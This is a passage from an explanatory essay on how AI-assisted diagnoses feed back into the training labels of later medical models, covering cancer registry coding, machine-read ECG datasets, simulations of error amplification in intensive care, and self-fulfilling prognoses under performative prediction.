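More accurate coding would make registries match pathologists' diagnoses even more closely. *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chinese pilot in which a language model coded tumours about as well as expert registrars, and better on some tasks. China has 2,806 registries, which cover more than 98% of its population. If similar software replaced most manual coding, registries would contain fewer random errors, but the recorded diagnoses would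 still reflect any threshold that pathologists had picked up from an AI.

Registries are also getting faster, which leaves less time to catch either problem. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which develops the models, credits them with helping to cut the delay between diagnosis and reporting from 22 months to 14, and the next goal is two months. Ding and colleagues describe a SEER pilot that made its first submission about two months after the end of the diagnosis year. After adjustment for late reports, its cancer rates were close to those from the usual 22-month process. They warn that relying on the early submission alone would leave less opportunity for validation. The close match is reassuring about the coding, but it would not reveal a shift in diagnosis, because both processes start from the same pathologists' reports.

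### What the Kentucky registry found in its own labels

*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains in unusual detail where a registry's labels came from. It covers the first step in the SEER workflow, deciding whether a pathology report is "reportable", meaning that the registry must count it. Kentucky's registry had been using a model trained on reports from Seattle. The model was 98.6% accurate in Seattle but raised many false alarms in Kentucky, so the registry trained its own.

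An automatic filter screened all of Kentucky's reports before anyone labelled them. Until November 2023, another company's program removed reports it classified as non-reportable before they reached the registry. Since then, most facilities have sent all their reports, and the Seattle model has filtered them. One registrar then sorts the reports that pass, working fast and keeping anything that might be a cancer. Hands and colleagues converted these decisions into labels for 1,380,533 training reports. They left out the reports that the Seattle model had rejected, because no person had checked them and early experiments gave better results without them.

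The test set, however, included a sample of the rejected reports so that its mix would resemble what the registry receives. It had 418,166 reports, none of them used in training, and about half of its labels came from the Seattle model alone.

| Error rate | Kentucky model | Seattle model |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable reports missed, whole holdout | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| False alarms, whole holdout | 9.7% | 18.3% |
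| False alarms, reports labelled by a person | 29.0% | 81.9% |

Neither comparison of false alarms is quite fair. Many of the reports labelled by a person were in the set only because the Seattle model had flagged them, so it was bound to flag most of them again. In the other half of the holdout, the Seattle model's own past outputs were the reference standard. Its false-alarm rate there was 1.8%, and would have been zero if the software that extracts text from incoming messages hadn't changed in the meantime. The Kentucky model flagged 4.6% of these reports, or roughly 9,600, and all of them counted as false alarms, including any cancers that the Seattle model had missed.

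A manual review gives some idea of who was right. The registry drew 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. Two specialists who had not assigned the original labels read each report in full, and a third settled their disagreements. They reversed 62 of the reportable labels and one of the non-reportable labels, which a registrar had given to a new leukaemia filed as "no cancer".

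The estimated share of reportable cases in this sample therefore fell from 0.500 to 0.398. The 0.500 comes from the design of the sample, not from Kentucky's cancer rate. In the full holdout, 37% of reports had a reportable label, and the same correction would lower that to about 30%.

Hands and colleagues attribute the noise to people labelling under tight timelines, not to AI, and the details support them. The registrars were told to keep doubtful reports, and 56 of the 62 reversed labels were in the category "needs review". The reviewers also had a narrower task than the registrars, because they had to judge each report on its text alone.

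Of the 300 non-reportable labels, 243 came from the Seattle model, and the reviewers reversed none of those. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of around 1%, or about 2,100 missed reports in the holdout. Still, the result suggests that a machine's label can be more reliable than that of a person in a hurry, at least for deciding whether a text mentions cancer.

More important for the feedback loop, the new model agreed with the original label in 61 of the 62 cases where that label was reversed. It had apparently learned the registrars' habit of keeping doubtful reports, though Hanson's co-workers in Kentucky had also chosen training weights that reduce missed cancers but increase false alarms. If the 62 are typical, the model's real false-alarm rate is, by a rough calculation, near 19%, about twice the published 9.7%. The test could not reveal this because its labels were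 biased in the same way as the training labels.

Here the tendency came from people, but the third premise still held: the next model learned the shift in its labels. A tendency that came from an AI could pass into the model in the same way. The study also shows one model affecting the next without changing any diagnosis. The Seattle model selected which recent reports a registrar would see, and Hands and colleagues acknowledge that their model is therefore not entirely independent of it.

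### Electrocardiograms and the machine's reading

Registry software works from a pathologist's conclusions, but an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, often comes with a diagnosis from the machine before any doctor has looked at it. ECG machines have produced such interpretations for decades, since long before current AI, and some of the largest datasets for training cardiac AI models include them.

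PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* contains about 800,000 electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings from nearly 160,000 patients at a Boston hospital, along with the ECG machines' measurements and written reports. Cardiologists had also read most of the recordings, but PhysioNet left the text of their readings for a later release, so the labels first available to developers came from the machines. *ECG-Chat* (2024) trained on about 619,000 of the recordings and describes each recording in the dataset as having several machine-generated reports.

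When the label is the machine's answer, that answer becomes the training target even if no doctor defers to it, so the adoption weight is in effect 1. A model that fits such labels well will also reproduce the older program's thresholds, such as how long an interval must be before it counts as abnormal.

Later models have used the cardiologists' reports. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) counts 800,035 recordings with a machine report and 623,566 with a cardiologist's report. Some of the cardiologists' reports contain no findings, only a remark, for example that the ordering physician had interpreted the recording. Excluding these leaves 490,780 recordings with a cardiologist's findings, or 61% of all recordings. For the other 39%, the machine's report is the only one of the two with a usable interpretation.

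These figures don't show how much the cardiologists corrected the machine. According to *MS-ECG-FM*, a cardiologist could consult the machine's report or ignore it. Someone with both sets of reports could count how often the cardiologist's final report differed from the machine's across the 490,780 recordings, but not how often it would have differed if the cardiologist had read the ECG alone. That second quantity, h, is also missing from the mammography experiment, where radiologists never read without suggestions.

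A language model may then turn the reports into labels. *TRACE* (2026) matched 609,272 recordings with cardiologists' reports and used a language model to reduce the reports to findings visible on the ECG. For atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* (2024) searched all 623,566 reports and found 68,165 that mentioned it or the related atrial flutter. A group of language models then classified what each of these reports stated, and cardiologists labelled 600 of them by hand as a test. As with the pathology reports, the test measures how accurately the models interpreted the text. If a cardiologist had left the machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a report, the test would still count atrial fibrillation as the correct answer.

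In other datasets, experts label the data with a program's help from the outset. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024) relies on annotations by cardiologists and technicians with help from a commercial ECG program, Marquette 12SL. These are assisted labels by the definition used for diagnoses, and there are too many recordings for any group of cardiologists to relabel from scratch.

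The smaller German dataset PTB-XL is better documented. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, describe 21,837 recordings, annotated by up to two cardiologists. The data come in ten parts, and people validated the labels in the last two, according to *ECG-image-database*. One field shows whether a report was first generated automatically, and another shows whether a person validated it. A developer can therefore test on the validated parts, or train with and without the automatic reports and see whether the model changes. The recordings date from 1989 to 1996, so even labels from that period can reflect a machine's influence.

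### What the record keeps about the AI

A hospital record could include simple fields like PTB-XL's two. Hospitals mostly exchange images in the DICOM format, and reports and results in formats from the standards body HL7. DICOM and the HL7 formats can both record that software took part.

In DICOM, a file that outlines a tumour on a scan has a field for whether the outline was made automatically, semi-automatically or manually, and another for the algorithm's name. A DICOM structured report can attribute a finding to a person or a device. HL7's older message format, which many laboratories still use, has fields for the responsible observer, the method and the equipment behind a result. Its newer standard, FHIR, has a separate provenance record that can list a device as a contributor. FHIR also has a tag for information asserted by an AI.

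These fields describe where an item came from. If the AI's "high grade" for the polyp is stored as a device's finding and the pathologist's "high grade" as a person's, the entries show that the two agree, but not whether the pathologist opened the AI's output before signing or would have written "low grade" without it. If the entries differ, the pathologist may have overruled the AI or never looked at its output. To separate "AI shown", "AI accepted" and "AI overridden", the hospital would also need to record when the output appeared on the screen and what the pathologist's diagnosis was beforehand.

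Hospitals may not fill in a field even when it exists, because much of this information is optional. It can also be lost when a hospital exports only the images and the signed text. Ding and colleagues call for registries to document the origin of both their models and their data. Part of this information already passes through SEER's software, because a coder either clicks on a prediction or enters a different code. If the system saved which of these happened, a developer could separate the accepted predictions from the other codes.

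Without such records, the AI-influenced share of a training set is hard to define. It could mean the share of cases in which someone saw an AI's output, or the much smaller share in which the output changed the label. Every report in Kentucky's training set had passed an automatic filter, but a person assigned the labels, and Hands and colleagues do not estimate how many labels would have differed without the filter. Hanson's figures for the national coding model do not establish either share.

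The share of reports made with AI assistance can be much larger than the share changed after the pathologist sees the AI's output. At the English hospitals where pathologists had to lock their prostate reports before opening the AI's output, they changed 21 of 386 reports afterwards. In a training set made from those reports, every label would be AI-assisted, but only about 5% would come from reports changed after the AI's output appeared. The hospitals could calculate the 5% figure only because they had kept the original reports.

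## How a threshold passes from one model to the next

The third premise, that the next model learns the shift in its labels, held for the Kentucky registry. The fourth, that nothing independent of the AI pulls the labels back, is a matter of degree, because most archives include some diagnoses made without AI, and readers often move only partway toward the AI's diagnosis. The strength of the feedback loop therefore depends on how much of a shift remains from one generation to the next despite these two influences.

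### Learning one labeller's habits

If models take their thresholds from their labels, models trained on different doctors' labels should disagree much as the doctors do. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues tested this with 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow (*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, 2023). Each consultant rated the same 60 sets of patient measurements on a five-point scale from stable to severely unstable, and the researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. All 11 models then rated 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, and half from patients who died there within the hour.

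The models agreed poorly, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.255. One consultant's model recognised the fewest of the patients who were about to leave, so the researchers call it the most reluctant to discharge. Two others recognised the most. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because the models were trained on only 60 cases and reproduced even their own consultants' ratings imperfectly.

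Combining the consultants' ratings by majority vote consistently produced suboptimal models. First discarding the sets of ratings that were hard for a model to learn usually gave the best results. In an archive of AI-assisted diagnoses, however, labels that closely follow an earlier model should be easy for a new model to learn, so this kind of filter might keep them and discard the more independent ones.

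In *Deep learning-enabled multi-organ segmentation in whole-body mouse scans* (2020), a model trained on one expert's outlines of mouse organs matched that expert's outlines on new scans more closely than a second expert's. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a 2024 review, warns that a model trained on one pathologist's annotations may pick up that pathologist's grading habits. A model can also pick up traits from labels written by an AI. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, a language model trained on higher-quality labels did better than one trained on the original AI-assisted labels. It also did better on other medical tests, though by a smaller margin.

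### The arithmetic of a shifting threshold

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how far such a shift can go. Suppose every diagnosis depends on a single severity score. Readers working alone use the threshold h, and the AI model in generation t uses the threshold m(t). Readers who see the AI's output use the threshold h + w(m(t) − h), where w is the adoption weight.

If a share a of the new labels is AI-assisted and the rest come from AI-free cases, the average threshold behind the labels is h + a·w·(m(t) − h). Training may also add a push of its own, b, each time. Developers might, for instance, penalise missed disease more heavily than false alarms, as the Kentucky registry did. The next model's distance from the readers' own threshold is then

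m(t+1) − h = a·w·(m(t) − h) + b.

If an error occurs once and nothing pushes the threshold further, each generation multiplies the error by a·w, so a share (a·w)ⁿ of it is left after n generations. If 80% of labels are AI-assisted and readers move halfway towards the AI, a·w is 0.4, and about 6% of the error remains after three generations. If a·w is 0.95, 86% remains. The error stays at its original size only if a·w is 1, and it never grows.

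A push that recurs at every training has a more lasting effect. The distance grows until the amount lost in each generation equals the amount added. Writing D for the distance at that stable point, D = a·w·D + b, which gives

D = b / (1 − a·w).

Suppose severity is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. If h is 0.5, readers working alone call 31% of lesions high grade. The first model starts at the same threshold, and each training then lowers it by 0.05, so b is −0.05. The table shows the share of lesions that later models would call high grade.

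| a·w | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 0.81 | 33% | 37% | 39% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 39% | 46% | 69% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 50% | never settles |

An a·w value of 0.81 could mean that 90% of labels are AI-assisted and the adoption weight is 0.9. When a·w is 1, every label is AI-assisted and readers fully adopt each new threshold, so the drift continues at the same pace in every generation.

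All four rows are the same after one generation, so a hospital that checked its figures after the first update could not tell whether the share of high-grade diagnoses would level off or double. The drift can also be slow. At 0.95, most of it comes after the tenth generation, which would take 20 years to reach if developers retrained every two years.

The adoption weights estimated from reader experiments ranged from below 0.2 to about 0.6. Even if every label were AI-assisted, a weight of 0.6 with the same push would raise the high-grade share only to about 35%. Under these assumptions, a large drift would require either a much bigger push or readers who follow the AI far more closely than those experiments suggest.

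The threshold moves back towards the readers' old threshold, which may not be the right one. If the first model's threshold was an improvement, the improvement disappears by the same arithmetic, and as quickly, as an error would.

The calculation also assumes that h, the readers' unaided threshold, stays fixed, but the medical students kept much of the AI's threshold after the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, reported the same lasting effect in three earlier experiments. If h moves a fraction c of the way towards the model's threshold in each generation, a share c / (1 − a·w + c) of a one-off error becomes permanent, because the readers' threshold has moved too. With a·w at 0.81 and c at 0.1, that share is about a third. If the error recurs in every generation, the drift never settles, because the readers' threshold, which had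 been limiting it, moves along with the model's.

### A bound on the total drift

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a general result of the same form. It considers data from the internet, where people may tag some photographs themselves and let a model tag others. In each round, people add m new labels (m is a count here, not a threshold) and the current model adds k. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

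Their bound depends on the calibration error, δ. In the simplest case, this is the most by which the share of cases that a trained model gives a certain label can differ from that label's share in its training data. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, then however many rounds follow, the model's share differs from the share in the original human labels by at most

(m + k)/m × δ.

If people write 1,000 of every 5,000 new labels, the factor is 5, and if they write half, it is 2. So if one round of training can raise the share of high-grade labels by at most one percentage point, the total rise is at most five points in the first case and two in the second.

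This matches the threshold formula with w equal to 1, because the model's answers enter the data unchanged. The AI's share of new labels, a, is then k/(m + k), so 1 − a is m/(m + k), and b/(1 − a) equals b(m + k)/m, with the push b in place of δ. One formula concerns thresholds and the other shares of labels, but in both the supply of fresh labels from outside the loop limits the drift, and there is no limit if m falls to zero.

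Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on a set of small images, half of them of dogs. They began with 50,000 labelled images and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points, and when it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. The models also became more accurate because the training set had grown tenfold, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift.

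In a second test the drift was much larger. The task was to describe photographs of activities, including the sex of the people in them, and the researchers looked at activities where about 70% of the human labels were female. The first model labeled 90% female. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. The bound set no useful limit here, because twice or five times an initial error of 20 points takes it past 100%.

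### How the minority label disappears

That jump from 70% to 90% happened during the first training, before any feedback. Taori and Hashimoto explain how such a jump can arise when images show hospital staff who could be either nurses or doctors, and the same reasoning applies to lesions on which experts disagree.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 300 polyps, of which experts have labelled 200 low grade and 100 high grade. If it labels them all low grade, it will match the experts in about 67% of cases. If it labels a random third high grade, to reproduce the experts' proportions, it will match them in only about 56%. Training for accuracy therefore favours labelling all 300 low grade.

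If the hospital records that model's answers for the next 300 such polyps, the archive will contain 600 of them, still with only 100 labelled high. The share labelled high will have fallen from one in three to one in six without any expert changing their mind, and another 300 answers would reduce it to one in nine. Had the experts split 2 to 1 the other way, the share of low grades would have shrunk instead, so this effect can move a threshold in either direction. In the photographs of activities, the model's labels likewise enlarged the existing majority, whether it was female or male.

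Assigning grades at random in those proportions would preserve them, but no hospital would grade patients that way. A hospital could store the model's estimate that such a polyp has a one-in-three chance of being called high grade, not just the likelier label.

The threshold formula, which averages the thresholds, is reasonable if developers set the new model to call about as many lesions high grade as the labels do. It does not hold if the new model instead gives every lesion its most likely label. If readers either copy the AI, with probability w, or ignore it, a share a·w of the lesions between the readers' threshold and the AI's get the AI's label. When that share is more than half, the next model adopts the AI's threshold completely, and when it is less than half, the model returns to h. With a share of 0.81, the drift would then continue without limit, as it does at 1, and with a share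 of 0.4 it would never exceed a single push. Differences among real readers would blur this cut-off.

A model can exaggerate a bias in its training labels. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people judged 53% of them to be "more sad". A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

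The cause was noise in the labels. When the researchers switched 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", the network learned the same 3% bias. When they used random labels with the same slight excess of "more sad", it labelled every group "more sad", because it had nothing else to learn from and always choosing the more common label was the best strategy. The network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than those people (66% against 63%), although its bias was about five times as large.

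New participants then worked with the biased network. On each trial they answered first and then saw the network's answer. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% before they worked with the network to 61% in the last block of trials, so their unaided threshold had moved.

If training multiplies a deviation by a factor g, a one-off error fades only while g·a·w is below 1. If g is 5, a·w would have to be below 0.2, and even modest adoption could push it above that. This comparison is crude, because the amplification can't continue once nearly all labels are the same, and it depends on how noisy the labels are. Amplification is likely in grades for borderline polyps, which are noisy. But AI assistance also makes readers more consistent, so it could reduce this kind of amplification even while it passes on the AI's bias.

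### A simulated loop in intensive care

The most detailed simulations with medical data are in two papers by George Adam and co-workers. Both mostly study worst cases, in which clinicians always accept the model's false alarms, and in both only false positives change labels. The first, the 2020 study that compared frozen and updated models on 31,269 intensive-care records, started with models that had a false-positive rate of 0.2. As new patients arrived, each false prediction of death could change a survivor's label, with a probability representing clinicians' trust in the model. The researchers then updated the model and reset its threshold, again aiming for a rate of 0.2.

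With full trust, the false-positive rate on a separate set of patients with clean labels kept rising. But the area under the curve (AUC), the measure developers most often report, stayed about the same.

AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients who died had scores of 80 and 55, and two who survived had scores of 52 and 30. The AUC is 1 because both patients who died had higher scores than both survivors. A threshold of 54 separates the two groups, while a threshold of 50 raises a false alarm for one survivor. Moving the threshold doesn't change anyone's score, so a model's AUC can stay the same even when its threshold has drifted.

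Resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the developers can check it only against the recorded labels. If 900 of 1,000 patients survive and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them, then with full trust all 180 are recorded as deaths. That leaves 720 recorded survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero. To bring the measured rate back to 20%, the developers lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. The model now wrongly predicts death for 324 of the 900 real survivors, or 36%. The true rate rises to 49% in the next round and 59% in the one after that.

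In this example, the false-positive rate f changes each round according to f(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.8·γ·f(t), where γ is the clinicians' trust. This has the same form as the threshold formula, but here the developers' own target drives the increase. With full trust the rate approaches 100%, while with a trust of 0.5 it settles at 33%. The real simulation also used the original, clean records when resetting the threshold, which should slow the rise. Leaving the threshold fixed made the effect stronger, presumably because retraining raises the scores of patients who resemble those with changed labels.

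Measuring a model's errors against records it helped create can be even more misleading than AUC. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) simulated models that predict a number from artificial data. When every new record copied the model's prediction, the difference between predictions and records shrank towards zero. The model appeared to improve because it was being compared with its own predictions.

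### Trust, updates and attempts at a cure

In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the model's false-positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians' trust in the model was between 0.5 and 0.9 than when trust was complete. Varying the clinicians' own false-positive rate from 1% to 20% made little difference. The simulation also included clinicians who trusted the model less as its false-positive rate on clean records increased. This limited the rise in false positives for XGBoost but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose so fast during the resets that the model produced fewer false alarms on the original records, which led the simulated clinicians to trust it more.

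The way developers updated the model also affected how much the false-positive rate rose. The worst method made one small adjustment using only the newest batch of records. Retraining fully on only the past year's records was also among the worst, although earlier research on data from the same hospital had favoured it because it adapted fastest to a new records system. The rate rose least with methods that kept the original training data and everything collected since. Keeping records from before the AI reduces *a*, the AI-assisted share in the threshold formula.

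On simple artificial data, the updated models got worse at first and then recovered. Clean labels kept arriving along with the corrupted ones, and the task was easy enough for the model to learn from the clean ones. So even a loop with full trust can avoid collapse if the model's correct answers and the cases it leaves alone provide enough good labels.

Adam and colleagues suggest tracking the share of recorded positive cases that the model had also classified as positive, since a rise after release can indicate a feedback loop. With 1,000 training records, their test detected the loop after 20 new records when the initial false-positive rate was 0.2, and after 440 when it was 0.05. In a hospital, though, the share could also rise because doctors are finding more real disease.

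The most effective remedy tested was to remove, before retraining, every new case that the model had called positive. The results were close to those from removing only the incorrect labels. Randomly dropping the estimated number of excess positive cases worked almost as well. Dropping the positive cases in which the model had the least confidence worked worse than dropping positive cases at random, although the low-confidence cases would seem the most likely to be wrong.

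Removing the predicted positives from a polyp archive would discard nearly all new high-grade lesions except those the AI had missed, so the next model would have to learn what severe disease looks like mainly from old cases. On the intensive-care records, this method improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so part of its success there may be specific to those data.

### Choosing a model that resists the loop

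The second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looks at decisions developers make before release. It uses "error amplification" for the decline of a model whose own errors have corrupted its later training labels. Hospitals often try out a new model in a silent trial, where it makes predictions for real patients but staff don't see them. Such a trial can't reveal error amplification, because predictions nobody sees can't change the labels. A model may therefore pass the trial and start to deteriorate only after release.

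Developers often pick the threshold that gives the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. On the intensive-care data, that threshold had a false-positive rate of 0.19. Another threshold, with a rate of 0.09, had a slightly worse F1 score, but models that started with it had better AUCs on average after the first few years of updates. The researchers recommend choosing a threshold by simulating several updates and comparing average performance over all of them.

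The share of healthy patients also matters. If 99% of cases are negative, a false-positive rate of 1% changes 0.99% of all labels in the worst case. That is about as many cases as there are true positives, so nearly half of the recorded positives would be false. Screening programmes, where most people are healthy, are therefore more exposed to this error than a clinic where most patients have the disease.

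Human correction helped more than a stricter threshold did. The researchers compared two models. The first had a false-positive rate of 0.2, and half of its false alarms changed a label. The second had a rate of 0.1, and all of its false alarms changed a label. Both corrupted about the same number of labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated much less. Its errors were corrected at random across all kinds of patient, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the errors closest to the boundary and leaves the high-confidence ones. Real readers probably fall between these two cases, because they don't correct errors at random. In the larynx experiment, pathologists using the AI kept missing cancer on the same six slides.

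Model size made no clear difference at an initial false-positive rate of 0.1. At 0.2, the largest neural network, with four hidden layers, deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, the simplest model, because it was flexible enough to fit the false labels along with the true ones. With clean labels and enough data, the large network was the better of the two. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, reduced the damage substantially.

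Taori and Hashimoto found that when they deliberately overfitted a language model to its training text, its bias towards repeating itself grew much less over the following rounds. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but the two are compatible. A model that fits its training data very closely tends to reproduce the mix of labels it was given, so it preserves false labels from an earlier model just as well as minority labels written by experts. Whether a flexible model is safer depends on which of these the archive contains.

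More frequent updates did little harm as long as the developers kept all the old data. When they used a sliding window, which drops the oldest records as new ones arrive, frequent updates made the deterioration significantly worse, because the clean records were eventually dropped.

Adam and colleagues also tried more sophisticated ways to find the corrupted labels, such as calculating how much each record helps or harms the model. In a dataset on incomes, these methods found random label errors better than chance but had more trouble with a model's errors. In a second dataset, on credit risk, none of them found the model's errors better than chance. A randomly wrong label stands out from similar cases, whereas a label that an earlier model got wrong usually resembles others that it got wrong in the same way.

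Removing all predicted positives again worked best on the intensive-care records. The second-best method gives less weight to records that conflict with a small set of clean ones, but it slowed learning when there was no feedback loop. The researchers recommend a third method, which needs fewer resources and adjusts the model's probabilities for the known false-positive rate. This method did less well on the income data.

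All of this concerns only false positives. That makes sense for deaths in intensive care, since wrongly predicting that a patient will survive doesn't prevent the death. But with diagnoses, readers can also copy an AI's misses, as they did in the NHS mammography experiment. The 2022 paper notes that its results would be the same in reverse if only false negatives changed labels, but neither paper simulates both at once. If readers copied every error of both kinds, and developers set no target that kept pushing the threshold, it would stay where the old model had put it.

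Adam and colleagues suggest correcting the labels by hand where experts can review cases cheaply. Because a model's prediction may sway the clinician, they also propose recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears. They would do this for a random sample of patients to limit the disruption to clinical work. Developers could then leave out the kinds of case where the model's predictions proved unreliable.

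## When a prediction changes the outcome it is later judged by

Adam and colleagues could see their simulated models getting worse because they had a clean record of who had lived and who had died. A hospital may not be able to get such a record by waiting to see which diagnoses were right, because the diagnosis also decides the treatment. If a pathologist and an AI system disagree about a polyp's grade and doctors remove it as "high grade", nobody will find out whether it would have become cancer.

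Many medical models predict an outcome directly, such as death in intensive care or sudden deterioration on a ward, and doctors use the prediction to try to change that outcome. The recorded outcome is accurate, but it describes a patient whose care the model influenced. This is called performative prediction, because using the prediction changes the data it is later tested or trained on.

### Retraining until nothing changes

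*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this idea its mathematical form. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed distribution of cases. The paper instead lets the distribution depend on the model, so D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. In one of its examples, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

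Retraining means collecting data while one model is in use and finding the model that fits those data best:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the smallest average error on D(θ(t)).

A model is stable if retraining on the data its use produces gives back the same model. It is optimal if no other model, used in its place, would have a smaller error on the resulting data. Developers can check stability with the data they have, but to check optimality they would need to know what would happen under models they have never used.

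A medical version of an example in the paper shows the difference. Suppose that, without any forecast, 70% of high-risk patients and 30% of low-risk patients die, and that the two groups are the same size. Forecasts lead doctors to move care from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. The high-risk death rate rises and the low-risk death rate falls, each by a quarter of the distance between that group's forecast and 50%. The first model forecasts 70% for the high-risk group, but 75% die when doctors use that forecast. The retrained model forecasts 75%, and about 76% die. With further retraining, the forecast and the death rate both settle at 76.7%.

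If μ is the original distance from 50% (20 points) and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect (0.25), the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε), or 26.7 points, above 50%. This formula has the same form as the one for a drifting threshold, b/(1 − a·w), because in both cases a fixed share of each generation's deviation carries over to the next.

For the high-risk group, the optimal forecast is 50% plus μ/(1 − 2ε), or 40 points. It predicts that 90% of the group will die, and 80% do. The forecast is too pessimistic, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179) because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone in a group has the same one. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which fits the world as it is, from steering, which pushes the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. "Optimal" here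 refers only to prediction error, which a model can minimise in ways that harm patients.

In this example every retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point. The general theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The second, γ, measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. The third, β, limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data change. If

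ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable point, and after k rounds the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original one. In words, the model's effect on the data has to be weak compared with how firmly the data fix the best model. Otherwise retraining may never settle. In a simulation based on credit records, Perdomo and colleagues found that it converged within a few rounds when the effect was weak and diverged when it was strong. A weak effect also keeps the stable and optimal models close together.

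A stable model can still be wrong, because stability only means that the data collected under the model give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. If readers copy the AI on every case, a threshold of 40, 50 or 60 would reproduce itself equally well, and the archive contains no evidence for choosing one over the others.

The basic theory also assumes that using the same model again always produces the same data, which may not be true in hospitals. For example, the medical students who kept an AI's threshold after the AI was removed would have labelled the same images differently before and after using the AI.

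### When a forecast leads doctors to withhold treatment

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical self-fulfilling prediction. ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, can keep some patients alive when their lungs fail. Because it is scarce and risky, a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on old records predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 0%.

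Suppose ECMO improves until 20% of these patients would survive with it. A model that predicts 0% is stable, because the hospital withholds the treatment and everyone dies. A model that predicts 20% is also stable, because the hospital gives the treatment and 20% survive. Retraining the first model never produces the second. The first even has the smaller prediction error, since it is right about every patient, so it is optimal by the definition above. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because with a strict 10% cut-off a tiny change in the forecast can change everybody's treatment.

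Another pathologist could regrade a polyp without the AI, but rechecking these patients' death certificates wouldn't help. The certificates are correct, and nobody knows what would have happened with ECMO. Similarly, *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* argues that doctors can't learn from a mistaken prognosis for a coma patient if it leads them to withdraw life support.

Doctors' forecasts have probably already affected medical records in this way. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and arrived at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Thirty-eight international experts reviewed these cases in small groups and estimated each patient's chance of waking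 up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, but all the experts on the case did so in only 227. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 203 cases. The median estimate was below 1%. So most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but a developer who labelled all 1,431 as having had no chance would be training on some wrong labels. The estimates can't show how many, because the experts often disagreed and knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

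*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would reduce the effect of withdrawn treatment on the next model. But the model would then depend more on patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, who may have been the ones who looked most likely to recover.

A model's usual performance figures may even improve while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the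 hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would help more.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. In the researchers' simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

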